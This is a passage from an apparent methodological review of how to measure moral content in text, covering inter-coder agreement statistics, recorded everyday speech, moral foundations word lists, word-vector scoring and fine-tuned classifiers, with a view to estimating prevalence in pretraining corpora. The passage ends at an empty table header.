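Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give an example from veterinary medicine. Two examiners checked the left eyes of 60 dogs for a defect that would rule out breeding, and they agreed on 53 of them, or 88%. Since both passed nearly every dog, the agreement expected by chance was 86%, and kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers altered the data so that passes and failures were about equally common, keeping the same seven disagreements, kappa rose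 to 0.77.

The prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, avoids this by fixing chance agreement at 50%, however rare one of the answers is. If *P*ₒ is the share of items on which two coders agree, the formula for kappa becomes

PABAK = (*P*ₒ − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2*P*ₒ − 1.

For the dogs, PABAK is 0.77 in both versions of the data.

PABAK can be high even when coders hardly ever agree on the rare category. *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* (Chen, Faris and colleagues, 2009) compared the diagnoses in a hospital database with patients' charts for 4,008 admissions. For anaemia caused by blood loss, PABAK was 0.97, yet among the records where either source listed the condition, both listed it in only 13%. Nearly all of the agreement came from records where neither source listed it. A high PABAK for moral content may likewise mainly reflect agreement about conversations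 that contain none.

How well coders agree on moral content also depends on the text and the procedure. *MoralBERT* (2024) uses 1,509 Facebook posts about vaccination, coded by nine researchers familiar with moral foundations theory. Their kappa was only 0.32. Trager and colleagues' two Portuguese coders scored above 0.6 on every label, but only after discussing their disagreements.

### What people guessed and what the recorders picked up

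Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023), in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, compared how often people think they talk about morality with how often they actually do. They first asked 581 Americans for estimates. When the question was what percentage of people's daily conversations touched on morality, the average answer was 25.2%. When morality was one of 15 topics, each with a slider that stopped at 50%, the average was 17.9%, compared with 22.7% for food and 8.0% for fashion. The average for morality across four versions of the question was 21.5%.

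For the observed figure, Atari and colleagues used recordings from 542 other people, who had worn the Electronically Activated Recorder for earlier studies. The device turns on automatically for short periods throughout the day. The researchers combined four groups, which they chose because they had access to the recordings.

| Group | People | Snippets coded | PABAK, moral or not |
|---|---|---|---|
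| Healthy adults in Atlanta, before and after a meditation course | 208 | 17,300 | 0.73 |
| Breast cancer patients and their partners in Arizona | 105 | 9,800 | 0.75 |
| Recently separated adults in Tucson | 122 | 16,900 | 0.85 |
| Adults aged 65 to 90 in Tucson | 107 | 7,000 | 0.91 |
| All | 542 | 51,000 | 0.80 |

In the Atlanta group, the device recorded either 50 seconds every 9 minutes or 30 seconds every 12 minutes, according to *Dispositional mindfulness in daily life* (Kaplan, Raison and colleagues, 2018). The older adults' devices recorded 30 seconds every 12 minutes, according to *Predicting Working Memory in Healthy Older Adults* (Ferrario, Luo and colleagues, 2022). Assistants transcribed only the wearer's side of each conversation, so coders often had to judge half an exchange. Only 7,450 of the 31,683 waking recordings contained any conversation. Atari and colleagues' percentages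 are shares of snippets with at least three transcribed words, and they would be much lower as shares of waking life.

Wearers cannot tell when the device is recording, which should make them less guarded. *New Evaluation of the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)* explains that they can delete recordings before researchers listen. The deleted clips may include quarrels and confessions, which probably contain more moral talk than most clips, but wearers delete only a small share.

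At least three trained undergraduates coded each snippet, using the ten labels from the coding guide plus an eleventh for thin moral language. Of the 50,961 snippets, 4.7% (about 2,400) were moral. The five foundations accounted for 3.9% of all snippets and thin moral language for the other 0.8%, so a tool limited to the foundations would have missed about one moral snippet in six.

Care was the most common concern. Purity was more common than fairness, which is unusual. Atari and colleagues attribute this largely to the Atlanta group, whose meditation course may have encouraged spiritual talk.

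Some of the labels cover remarks that few people would call moral judgments. In one snippet coded as degradation, the vice opposed to purity, someone says "Ew" and remarks that something looks disgusting. Another, coded as care, is little more than "I love you". *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development* reports the same difficulty in conversations between children and their caretakers, where sentences about purity were mostly about physical dirt, although the adults surveyed for that study considered them morally relevant. A stricter definition would lower the 4.7%, though it is hard to say by how much.

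The voting rule also affects the estimate. A PABAK of 0.80 means that coders gave the same answer 90% of the time, so they disagreed about 10% of snippets, more than twice the share finally counted as moral. If the 90% is an average over pairs of coders, the share of snippets with a split vote is larger still. When three coders split, two of the three pairs disagree, so a 10% disagreement rate between pairs implies that 15% of snippets had a split vote. With four coders, the figure is between 15% and 20%. At least one coder called each of those snippets moral, so counting every snippet that any coder considered moral would then give a figure at least three times as high as 4.7%.

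Agreement on the individual labels ranges from 0.94 for degradation to 1.00 for subversion. As with the anaemia diagnoses, these figures are probably high because coders seldom used the labels.

### The Facebook posts

Atari and colleagues also counted moral content in the private Facebook posts of volunteers from yourmorals.org, a research website. After removing very short and non-English posts, they had 111,886 posts with an average length of 28.6 tokens. That was too many to code by hand, so coders labelled about 7,000 posts, half drawn at random and half chosen by a word-embedding method as likely to contain moral content. The researchers then trained a small language model to classify posts, first on 35,000 tweets that others had coded and then on the labelled Facebook posts.

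The classifier found moral content in about 2,500 posts, or 2.2% of the total. Fairness and cheating made up 47.5% of this content, and care and harm 31.4%, whereas care had dominated in speech. This may be because people complain about injustice to an audience but express affection mainly in person.

This figure is less reliable than the one for speech. PABAK for the hand-coded posts was only 0.59, which means that coders agreed about 80% of the time, and Atari and colleagues advise some caution. Agreement may have been low partly because half the posts were chosen because they seemed likely to be moral. The classifier then added more errors. It also had no label for thin moral language, so its 2.2% should be compared with the 3.9% for speech, not the 4.7%. The figure can be checked against the coders' labels for the 3,500 randomly chosen posts, which give an estimate that does not depend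 on the classifier.

### Moral events in the past hour

An earlier study, *Morality in everyday life* (2014), found a much higher figure. Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues signaled 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their smartphones five times a day for three days. Each time, participants reported whether they had committed, experienced, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. Of their 13,240 reports, 28.9% described such an act (15.3% moral and 13.6% immoral).

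The study measured events, most of which do not require anyone to talk about morality. Giving up a seat on the bus counts even if nobody mentions it, and so does hearing about a politician's bribe, even if the participant never discusses it.

Hofmann and colleagues asked people to look for moral acts, while Atari and colleagues recorded whatever people happened to say. Atari and colleagues argue that asking directly prompts people to search for examples and encourages flattering answers. Hofmann's participants did report committing more moral acts than immoral ones, which fits that explanation but could also be true. But recordings miss moral thoughts that people keep to themselves, so neither method gives a definitive measure of how much morality features in everyday life.

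The five foundations together covered 80.1% of the events, and about half of all events concerned care or harm. Honesty, which is not one of the five, accounted for another 12.8%, nearly as much as fairness. The guide that Trager and colleagues print defines cheating to include dishonesty, so coders can put some lies there, but other cases may fit none of the ten labels.

### How the length of a unit changes the share

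Hofmann and colleagues asked about an hour, and Atari and colleagues' volunteers guessed about whole conversations, but the coders judged snippets of less than a minute. A longer unit has more chances to contain something moral. If a share *p* of snippets is moral and snippets are independent of one another, a unit as long as *n* snippets contains at least one moral snippet with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

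With *p* at 4.7%, a page as long as 20 snippets would contain at least one moral snippet about 62% of the time. A conversation five snippets long would contain one 21.4% of the time, which is almost exactly what people guessed. An hour contains 120 half-minutes, so if 0.28% of half-minutes contained a moral event, 28.9% of hours would too. In principle, the length of the unit could explain both gaps even if no one exaggerated.

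In practice it probably explains only part of them, because snippets are not independent. Arguments about a will or an affair tend to continue from one snippet to the next, so moral snippets come in runs, and a given number of them comes from fewer conversations. The last column of the table below shows the result if moral snippets always come in blocks of five.

| Length of unit | At least one moral snippet, if independent | At least one moral snippet, if in blocks of five |
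|---|---|---|
| 1 snippet | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 5 snippets | 21.4% | 4.7% |
| 20 snippets | 61.8% | 17.5% |
| 100 snippets | 99.2% | 61.8% |

With 4.7% of snippets moral, the share of 20-snippet pages with some moral content could be 62%, 17.5% or 4.7%, depending on how the moral snippets are clustered. The lowest figure assumes that every page is either entirely moral or entirely non-moral. The recordings cannot show which figure is closest, because the device was off for most of the time between snippets.

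The same arithmetic affects comparisons between corpora. C4's pages average about 430 tokens, the length of roughly 15 of Atari and colleagues' Facebook posts, and Essential-Web's average about 1,000, the length of roughly 35. If moral passages were as common in both corpora as in those posts, and scattered independently, about 28% of C4's pages and 54% of Essential-Web's would contain some moral content. Essential-Web's share would be nearly twice as high only because its pages are longer.

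The 4.7% is also less precise than expected from a sample of 50,961 snippets, because the snippets come from 542 people, an average of 94 each, and some people moralize far more than others. The margin of error would be about 0.2 percentage points if the snippets were independent, but this clustering makes it larger.

### From private talk to web pages

The 4.7% and 2.2% figures are not estimates for a pretraining corpus. The recordings come from four convenience samples in two American states, and three of these groups were made up of people who had recently faced cancer or a separation, or who were over 65. The Facebook volunteers all came through a site about morality, so they may well be more interested in it than most people. All the participants lived in the United States, and Atari and colleagues warn against applying the results to cultures with stricter norms, where people may talk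 about morality more or less often.

The type of text matters at least as much. Much everyday speech is about keys, dinner and who is picking up the children, and little of that reaches the web. Public writing may also moralize more than private talk. Atari and colleagues chose private posts over tweets partly for this reason, since politicians and activists often use moral language to reach a wide audience, and posts with moral words tend to spread further. But a web crawl also contains patents, product listings and stock tips, which don't discuss how people should behave. Some of these differences raise the moral share of web text relative to everyday speech and others lower it, and we can't tell from the speech study which effect is stronger.

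Other hand-coded collections are closer to web text but are no better for estimating prevalence, because their share of moral content depends heavily on which topics and forums the researchers picked. The two best known, one of 35,000 tweets and one of 16,000 Reddit comments, are used mainly to train classifiers. According to Hemmatian and colleagues, the tweets come from seven selected topics and the comments from 12 forums.

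The gap between people's impressions of how often moral topics come up and the actual counts is more likely to carry over to web text. People remember an argument about a will better than forty exchanges about groceries, and web readers presumably remember arguments better than product pages. Millidge's remark that humans love to discuss values is such an impression. It could be right about the web, but it is not evidence of how much web text is about values.

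A direct count of moral passages in a corpus would not need a large sample. If about 5% of passages are moral, coders would need to read about 1,800, each drawn at random from a different page, to estimate the share to within one percentage point. That is less than a twentieth of what Atari and colleagues' coders read. Researchers would still have to choose the length of the passages, whether a remark like "Ew" counts as moral, and how many coders must agree. Each choice could change the result by more than one point.

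## Counting moral words with dictionaries

A computer can go through every word of a corpus, which no team of coders could do. The simplest way to use it is to look up each word in a dictionary, which here means a fixed list of words that researchers have sorted into categories such as care and fairness. Each match is a hit, and a text's score in a category is

score = 100 × (number of hits) / (number of words).

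Many entries are stems marked with an asterisk, which match every word that begins with those letters. For example, nation\* matches "nation", "national" and "nationalistic". The score is the percentage of words that match. Converting it into a percentage of moral sentences or pages requires knowing how often a match belongs to a moral statement and how many moral statements contain no match.

### Three lists

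Most later work builds on the Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD), a list of 295 words and stems from Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*. Graham and five research assistants used thesauruses and talks with colleagues to collect as many synonyms, antonyms and associations as they could for the names of the five moral foundations. Graham and Haidt then cut words that seemed only distantly related or whose main meaning is not moral. They dropped "just", for example, because it more often means "only" than "fair". A separate category holds general words such as "good", "evil" and "wrong", but many studies leave it out.

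Jeremy Frimer and colleagues released a longer version, MFD 2.0, in 2019. They began with typical words for each foundation, had a computer suggest words that people use in similar contexts, and chose by hand which to keep. They recommend MFD 2.0 over the original, according to *data_dictionary_MFD*, the documentation for a free copy.

The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD), which Hopp and colleagues published in 2021, is built from readers' annotations of news articles. Its developers recruited 854 people online, assigned each of them one foundation per article, and asked them to highlight the passages that reflected it. Each word has a weight for each of the five foundations, which is the share of its appearances that people looking for that foundation highlighted. For example, people looking for care highlighted "suffer" 32% of the time it appeared, so its care weight is 0.32.

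Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, compared the three lists.

| | MFD | MFD 2.0 | eMFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 295 words and stems | 2,104 words | 3,270 words |
| Who chose the words | Researchers | Researchers, from a computer's suggestions | Online readers, by highlighting news |
| Value of a match | One hit | One hit | Five weights between 0 and 1 |
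| Some entries for care | compassion\*, cruel\*, protect\*, war | empathized, genocide, nurse, pity | tortured, cruel, pocket, drivers |
| Some entries for authority | obey\*, law, control, mother | boss, emperor, father, police | elect, rebellion, throwing, sponsored |

The lists overlap surprisingly little. One version of the MFD, with its stems written out as whole words, has 591 words, and only 281 of them are also in MFD 2.0. Almost 90% of the words in the eMFD appear in neither of the others. Two lists can also put the same word in different categories. For example, "mother" is under authority in the MFD but under care in MFD 2.0.

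Some of the eMFD's highest weights seem odd, with "pocket" and "drivers" near the top for care and "swamp" and "rigged" near the top for sanctity. A word's weight comes from the passages that contain it, so a word can score highly without a moral meaning of its own. The source articles date from late 2016 and early 2017, when American news often mentioned Donald Trump's promise to drain the swamp.

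The eMFD's usual score is also unsuitable for measuring how much moral language a text contains. It averages the weights over the matching words rather than over all the words in the text, so a page with one match in 1,000 words can score higher than a sermon with many matches.

Dividing the number of matches by the number of words would avoid this. The GDELT Project's *Extended Moral Foundation Dictionary (eMFD) Added To GCAM!* describes such a count for its collection of news articles. But the eMFD contains so many common words that counting its matches is nearly the same as counting words, and reveals little about morality. In 6,800 Reddit posts about family, Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between the length of a post and its number of eMFD matches, compared with 0.59 for the MFD and 0.72 for MFD 2.0.

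*A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) describes two further word lists. MoralStrength rates about 1,000 words by how strongly they relate to each foundation, and an offshoot of it covers liberty.

### Two sentences put through the MFD

Consider an announcement from a water company:

"In order to protect the new pipes, the water authority will control the pressure and clean each joint before March."

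Six of the sentence's 20 words match the 2009 list. "Order", "authority" and "control" count towards authority, "protect" towards care, "clean" towards purity and "joint" towards loyalty. The sentence scores 30% and has words from four of the five foundations, but it makes no moral judgment.

Now consider a small betrayal:

"While Ruth was in the shower, her sister took Ruth's diary from the drawer, read every page and put it back."

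None of these 21 words is on the list, so the score is zero, although most readers would think the sister had done something wrong. If Ruth's mother had done it instead, the sentence would get one hit for authority and a score of 4.8%, because "mother" is on the list. Adding "That was wrong" would add no hits unless the researcher had included the optional category of general moral words.

These sentences are extreme cases, but text like the first is common on the web. C4 contains many patents, with phrases like "a second member secured to the joint to control its position", in which five of the 11 words are hits. Financial pages mention "securities", which matches secur\*, and "gross" profit, which counts towards purity. Medical pages contain many words that match disease\*, sick\* and steril\*, all purity entries. A raw MFD count on C4 would therefore probably include many words from engineering,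 finance and medicine.

Stems can also match unrelated words that start with the same letters. *Moral-Language Use by U.S. Political Elites* (Wang and Inbar, 2020) gives the example of happ\*, which would match "happened" as well as "happy". In the MFD, harm\* matches "harmonic". MFD 2.0 mostly lists whole words, so it can miss other forms of the same word. It contains "deify" but not "deified", so a program has to reduce words to their basic forms before looking them up.

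Longer texts have more chances to produce an accidental match. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Reddit post of about 140 words by someone who has given up on a sister addicted to meth. MFD 2.0 matches the post to authority only because it says the sister "refuses" help. If each word had an independent 1% chance of matching, 96% of 320-word pages (about the average length in C4) would contain at least one match. Counting every page with a match as moral would then label almost the whole corpus moral.

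### Negation, quotation and American English

A dictionary count ignores word order and context, but how much this matters depends on the research question. For example, "He was never cruel to her" counts as a hit for cruel\*. That is an error if the researcher wants to know whether people are praising or condemning, but not if the goal is only to measure how much moral judgment a corpus contains, since denying that someone was cruel is also a moral judgment.

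Quotation causes a similar problem. When a historian quotes a slaveholder on the duty of obedience, the quoted passage produces the same hits as the original, so a word list cannot distinguish reporting a belief from endorsing it.

Words with several senses are a problem for either purpose. In a 2012 blog post, *Which party owns which words?*, Haidt compared how often Democrats and Republicans in Congress used various moral words. He cited two recent uses of "authority", one referring to an expert on Islamic culture and the other to powers that Congress had delegated to the government of Washington, D.C. Haidt, who had helped create the MFD, wrote that such uses should not really count.

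The lists also reflect their American origins. Researchers at the University of Virginia wrote the MFD with American spelling, so honor\* does not match "honour". Differences in moral vocabulary are harder to fix. "Piety" is an entry for purity, so an essay on filial piety, the duty children owe their parents, would count towards purity even though its subject is much closer to authority. The eMFD's readers were all from the United States and judged articles mostly from American outlets.

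### What happened when people read the hits

Graham and colleagues built the MFD to compare sermons from two American churches, the liberal Unitarian Universalists and the conservative Southern Baptists. They had first tried party convention speeches, but these contained so many policy proposals and appeals to the political centre that simple word counts could not pick out their distinctive moral content. For the sermons, they expected more care and fairness words from the Unitarians and more words for the other three foundations from the Baptists. The raw counts matched these expectations, with one exception.

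| Share of all words (%) | 69 Unitarian sermons | 34 Southern Baptist sermons |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Loyalty | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Authority | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| Purity | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| **Total** | **1.89** | **2.20** |

The researchers then collected all 3,281 occurrences of the 23 words and stems that differed most between the churches. Raters who didn't know which church a passage came from scored it 1 if it supported the foundation, −1 if it rejected it, and 0 if it was unclear or irrelevant. For loyalty words, the average score was 0.26 in Unitarian sermons and 0.44 in Baptist ones, which reversed the direction of the raw count. Unitarians said "group" and "individual" more often, but frequently to praise independence from the group.

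Reading also showed that the same word could refer to quite different things. Most of the 78 Unitarian uses of "war" were about Iraq, but none of the 18 Baptist uses were. The Baptist uses tended to describe a war between heaven and hell.

A dictionary score doesn't measure the share of a text that is moral. In the table, only about 2% of the words in these sermons are hits, and slightly fewer if words listed under two foundations count once. The notice about water pipes scores roughly 15 times as high. Yet sermons are among the most concentrated moral writing, and much of the other 98% of their words belongs to stories and arguments about how to live.

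### Scoring meaning with word vectors

Word lists miss any moral word their compilers forgot. The MFD, for example, has no entry for "heartless". Distributed dictionary representations, a method Garten and colleagues published in 2018, is meant to solve this by comparing meanings instead of spellings.

It relies on word vectors, which are lists of a few hundred numbers that a program learns for each word from the company the word keeps in a large body of text. Words that people use in similar contexts, such as "car" and "automobile", get similar vectors. The researcher picks a few seed words for a concept. Wang and Inbar used "suffer", "cruel", "hurt" and "harm" for violations of care. The program averages the seed words' vectors to represent the concept, and averages the vectors of all the words in a text to represent the text. If the vectors of a set of *n* words are **w**₁ to **w**ₙ, their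 average is

**c** = (**w**₁ + **w**₂ + … + **w**ₙ) / *n*.

The text's score is the cosine similarity between its own average, **c**ₜ, and the concept's average, **c**ₖ:

similarity = (**c**ₜ · **c**ₖ) / (|**c**ₜ| × |**c**ₖ|).

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the products, and the bars mean a vector's length. The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In two dimensions, a text at (3, 4) and a concept at (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96.

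A text that calls someone heartless can now score highly without containing a seed word, because "heartless" presumably lies close to "cruel". But like a word count, the method ignores word order, so "She was cruel to him" and "He was cruel to her" get nearly the same score. A single cruel remark in a long page also barely changes the average, which includes hundreds of other words.

The main difficulty in using similarity scores to measure how much moral text a corpus contains is that every text has some similarity to every concept. The scores rank texts from most to least similar but do not show where moral text begins. Turning them into a percentage requires a cut-off, and the only sensible way to choose one is to use texts that people have already labelled.

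### How well the scores match human labels

Wang and Inbar checked the vector method against human ratings of some of the tweets in their study. It achieved an average F1 of 0.865, a combined measure of precision and recall that is high only when both are high. Wang and Inbar also cite tests by Garten and colleagues in which the method was much more accurate than word counts.

Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite order, with word lists doing somewhat better than vector similarity. They tested both on tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments that people had labelled with the five foundations. They measured AUC, the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a random text with a foundation than to a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and vector similarity achieved only 0.51 to 0.59. Each newer word list tended to improve on the one before, but all the lists did worse than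 trained classifiers.

The two studies used different texts, seed words and vectors, and their measures are not directly comparable. Nguyen and colleagues also averaged virtue and vice words together, such as "kindness" and "cruel", while Wang and Inbar kept them separate. Whatever the reason for the disagreement, the vector method is evidently sensitive to how researchers set it up, and a good result on politicians' tweets may not hold for other text.

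Neither study tested whether a tool can find the occasional moral passage in a random sample of web pages, which is what matters most for a pretraining corpus. Nguyen and colleagues' collections had unusually high rates of moral content. People had labelled 31.5% of the texts as concerning care and 30.0% as concerning fairness. One of their further tests used only written rules of conduct, such as advice to temper honesty with compassion. In that test, word lists often did barely better than chance at identifying which foundation a rule involved.

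### Political speech and the choice of dictionary

Errors in moral dictionaries sometimes change the conclusions of research on political speech. Wang and Inbar report that Frimer, the creator of MFD 2.0, analysed party platforms, speeches in Congress and State of the Union addresses in a 2020 study. Whether liberals or conservatives used more language from a given foundation depended on the dictionary.

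Haidt's blog post first used "respect" as one of its two words for authority, but Democrats said it more than Republicans did. A reader objected that "respect" was a poor stand-in for authority, since liberals often ask people to respect the dignity of individuals. Haidt tried "obedience" instead, found that Republicans used it more, and replaced the word in the post. The objection and the change were both reasonable, but the change replaced a word whose use contradicted the theory with one whose use supported it.

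Nguyen and colleagues found similar instability on Reddit when they repeated an earlier study of posts from r/AmItheAsshole. In posts about family and marriage, MFD 2.0 identified every foundation except fairness as prominent, while their own trained classifier identified only loyalty. The two methods also gave different results for most of the study's 47 topics.

Some disagreements also arise because moral language itself changes over time. Wang and Inbar scored 687,360 tweets that members of Congress posted between January 2016 and January 2018. Democrats used more language from every foundation than Republicans, by 0.19 to 0.39 standard deviations, and their use increased after Trump's election. In 2.6 million speeches in Congress from 1981 to 2017, both parties used more of most kinds of moral language when they were in the minority. Two studies using the same dictionary could therefore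 reach opposite conclusions about the parties if they sampled different years. The date of a web crawl presumably matters too, since a snapshot from an election month may contain more moral argument than one from a quiet summer.

### A century of moral words in books

The largest dictionary studies of morality use Google Books, a collection of digitized books for which Google publishes yearly word frequencies. Kesebir and Kesebir (2012) tracked how often virtue words appeared in American books over the 20th century. General terms such as "conscience" and "character" became less frequent, as did 74% of 50 words for specific virtues, such as "honesty" and "kindness".

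Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam, in *Twentieth century morality* (2019), extended this to vices and the five foundations. They took 304 words and stems from the MFD, including 41 general moral terms, and tracked their frequency from 1900 to 2007 in an English-language collection of about half a trillion words. They expressed each term's frequency in each year as a percentage of its peak-year frequency, then averaged the terms in each category.

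| Category | Correlation with year | Change along a straight line, 1900–2007 | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| General morality | −0.92 | −30 points | Falls until about 1980, then rises sharply |
| Purity | −0.88 | −26 points | Falls until about 1980, then rises sharply |
| Authority | −0.37 | −4 points | Dips, peaks in the late 1960s, falls again |
| Care | −0.06 | −1 point | Drifts down until about 1960, rises steeply from about 1980 |
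| Fairness | 0.24 | +1 point | Nearly flat |
| Loyalty | 0.97 | +24 points | Rises steadily |

A correlation shows how closely a series follows a straight line, not how steep the line is. The third column gives the steepness, which is calculated from the correlation and how widely each series varies. Both columns are misleading for care words because their trend is curved. A straight line explains 0.3% of the variation in care words, and allowing it to bend once explains another 74%. General moral words rebounded after 1980, which qualifies the simple decline that Kesebir and Kesebir described.

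The fairness result is unreliable for a different reason. When Wheeler and colleagues randomly split each category's words in half, the two halves usually rose and fell together, but for fairness they moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.82. The MFD's fairness list mixes words like "justice" and "bigot\*" with mostly scientific terms such as "constant", "equivalent" and "homologous", and the use of these two groups may have changed differently over time.

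These figures don't measure how much moral language books contain. Each term's peak frequency is set to 100, so a rare word and a very common one affect the average equally. Wheeler and colleagues can conclude that general moral words became less common for most of the century, but their scores would be the same if every such word had been ten times as frequent throughout.

### Why a trend can survive when the level is wrong

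It may seem strange to trust a count for changes but not for amounts. The reason is that steady errors cancel out when one measurement is subtracted from another. If *p* is the true share of moral sentences, *r* is the tool's recall and *f* is the share of ordinary sentences that it wrongly flags, the share it flags is

*m* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*r* − *f*)*p*.

If the tool flags the same fraction *r* of moral sentences and the same fraction *f* of ordinary sentences at two dates, the change in the flagged share is (*r* − *f*) times the change in the true share of moral sentences. The measured change therefore has the right direction as long as *r* is greater than *f*.

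The tool in the earlier example, with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95%, flags 5.85% of sentences when 1% are moral and 6.70% when 2% are. Both figures are far too high, but the increase of 0.85 points is close to the true increase of one point. The proportional change is much too small, because the flagged share rises by only about 15% when the true share doubles.

The cancellation fails if the error rate changes between the two dates. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 5% of ordinary sentences at the first date but 4% at the second, perhaps because the mix of books has changed. The flagged share at the second date is then 5.72%, slightly lower than at the first, even though the true share has doubled.

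Something similar may affect Google Books, since Wheeler and colleagues note that the collection may include increasing amounts of scientific writing over the century. They argue that this should reduce the share of moral language, so it cannot easily explain why some categories rose. That is convincing for a word like "evil", but less so for dictionary words that scientists use in technical senses, because those would become more common as scientific writing did.

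Comparisons between corpora also require the tool's errors to be similar in each corpus, which is harder to meet. The errors may be fairly steady from one year of books to the next, but they are unlikely to be the same for patents as for personal blogs. If a quality filter removed patents and kept essays, the MFD score could fall while the share of moral text rose.

### What dictionaries are good for

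The main argument for dictionaries is that they are cheap to run, because a computer can look up a word almost instantly. If each processor handled a million tokens a second, 1,000 processors could go through the 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 in a little over four hours. By contrast, Wettig and colleagues found it too expensive to run a large language model on 200 billion tokens, about 1.3% as many.

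Dictionaries are also transparent. Nguyen and colleagues, who criticize dictionaries, grant that they need no training and show directly which words produced a score. This is how Graham and colleagues traced the unexpected result for loyalty to "group" and "individual". Anyone who suspects that patents are inflating a score can list the most frequent hits, find "member" and "joint" near the top, and remove those words.

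Two teams that use the same word list, the same text and the same rules for splitting it into words will get the same count, even years apart. This makes dictionaries well suited to tracking a series of crawls or checking what a filter did to one kind of page. Comparing personal blogs before and after filtering, rather than whole corpora, would keep the errors more nearly constant, because "joint" and "authority" should mean much the same things in both sets of blogs.

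## Classifiers that detect moral content, and how to correct their errors

A dictionary method counts "authority" as a moral word whether it refers to a father or a water company. A trained classifier can often tell the two apart because it uses the surrounding words. Researchers give it thousands of texts that people have labelled, and an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its output matches most of the labels. It can then label millions of new texts. Its accuracy depends on how closely the new texts resemble the ones people labelled. The main labelled collections come from places where people argue about right and wrong far more than they do on an average web page.

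### Tweets and comments picked for their moral content

Most moral classifiers are trained on two collections of labeled text. One is the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which Joe Hoover and colleagues published in 2020. It has 35,108 tweets, about 5,000 on each of seven topics: Black Lives Matter, All Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests, the 2016 US presidential election, #MeToo, hate speech and Hurricane Sandy. At least three of 23 trained coders labeled each tweet with one or more of the ten virtues and vices of moral foundations theory, or marked it as non-moral.

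*The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) describes the second collection, 16,123 comments from 12 Reddit forums. The researchers chose forums where they expected a wide range of moral concerns, such as r/politics, r/confession and r/relationship_advice. Even there, too few comments had moral content for a random sample to be useful, so they used word vectors to score every comment by its similarity to moral seed words, and drew half of the collection from comments in the top 5% for at least one moral concern.

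Moral content is therefore far more common in both collections than in everyday talk, though the share depends on how many coders have to agree. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) counts a text as moral if at least one coder gave it one of the five foundations. The paper doesn't state the resulting shares, but readers can calculate them from the error rates it reports.

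| Texts | What counts as moral | Moral share |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets on six of the seven topics | More than half of the coders chose a moral label | 62% |
| Tweets | At least one coder chose a foundation | about 79% |
| Reddit comments | More than half of the coders found something moral, including thin moral language | 37% to 43% |
| Reddit comments | At least one coder chose a foundation | about 57% |
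| Recorded everyday speech (Atari and colleagues) | Coders found something moral, including thin moral language | 4.7% |

The third row is a range because the Reddit corpus has two possible totals. Coders found nothing moral in 10,220 comments, so the share with moral content is 37% using the published total of 16,123 comments, or 43% using the roughly 17,800 comments obtained by adding up the counts for each forum.

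The share of comments with moral content also varies widely by forum. It was about 67% in the sampled comments from r/relationship_advice and 14% in those from r/nostalgia, where people share memories of old toys and television. Because of how the researchers drew the sample, neither figure is an estimate for the whole forum.

### How Mformer and MoralBERT learn

The two best-known moral classifiers, Mformer and MoralBERT, both start from a small language model already trained on ordinary text. The model turns each text into a list of 768 numbers, and a final layer converts that list into a score between 0 and 1 for a given moral concern. Fine-tuning then adjusts the whole network using the labelled examples.

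For Mformer, Nguyen and colleagues combined 34,987 tweets, 17,886 Reddit comments and 34,262 sentences from the news articles used to build the eMFD. They labeled a text with a moral foundation if at least one coder had marked it. They trained a separate classifier for each of the five foundations on 90% of the texts and tested it on the rest. A single model with five outputs would have taken less compute to run, but its AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking) was 11% to 19% lower.

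*MoralBERT* has ten main classifiers, one for each virtue and each vice. Its developers trained them on tweets, Reddit comments and Facebook posts about vaccination, and accepted a label only if at least half of the coders had chosen it. Most labels are rare, so the developers gave the rare ones extra weight during training. This helps a classifier detect uncommon moral concerns, but it can also make the classifier flag them too often and so overestimate how common they are in a corpus.

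Both tools do better than word lists on texts like those they were trained on. Mformer's AUC was between 0.83 and 0.85 for every foundation. It reached 0.91 for authority in tweets but only 0.71 to 0.75 on news sentences. The better of two MoralBERT versions had an average F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.26 for a word list and 0.31 for GPT-4.

Neither tool has a label for thin moral language, such as a comment that merely calls something wrong. This was the most common moral label in the Reddit corpus, with 2,414 comments, compared with 2,032 for care. Mformer's training data labels such comments as having no foundation, so the classifier learns to give them low scores.

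A high AUC also doesn't mean that a classifier can measure how much moral text a corpus contains, because its scores, like vector similarities, need a cut-off before they can be turned into counts. In a study of Reddit arguments, Nguyen and colleagues marked a post as containing a moral foundation if its score for that foundation was in the top 20%. That is reasonable for comparing posts, but it would give a prevalence of 20% for any corpus, however little moral content it had.

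### Unfamiliar text

MoralBERT's average F1 fell to 0.22 when it was trained only on tweets and Reddit comments and tested on the Facebook posts. A version designed to transfer better between sites scored 0.24. It adds a component that predicts which site a text came from, and the main model is trained to produce representations that make this prediction fail. Some of the drop may be due to the Facebook labels, on which agreement between coders was low.

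For measuring amounts, it helps to look at precision and recall separately. The number of correct flags equals the number of flagged texts times precision, and also the number of moral texts times recall. It follows that

flagged share / true share = recall / precision.

The last column of the table applies this to results from Trager and colleagues, who trained classifiers on one corpus and tested them on the other.

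| Trained on | Tested on | Foundation | Precision | Recall | Flagged share ÷ true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
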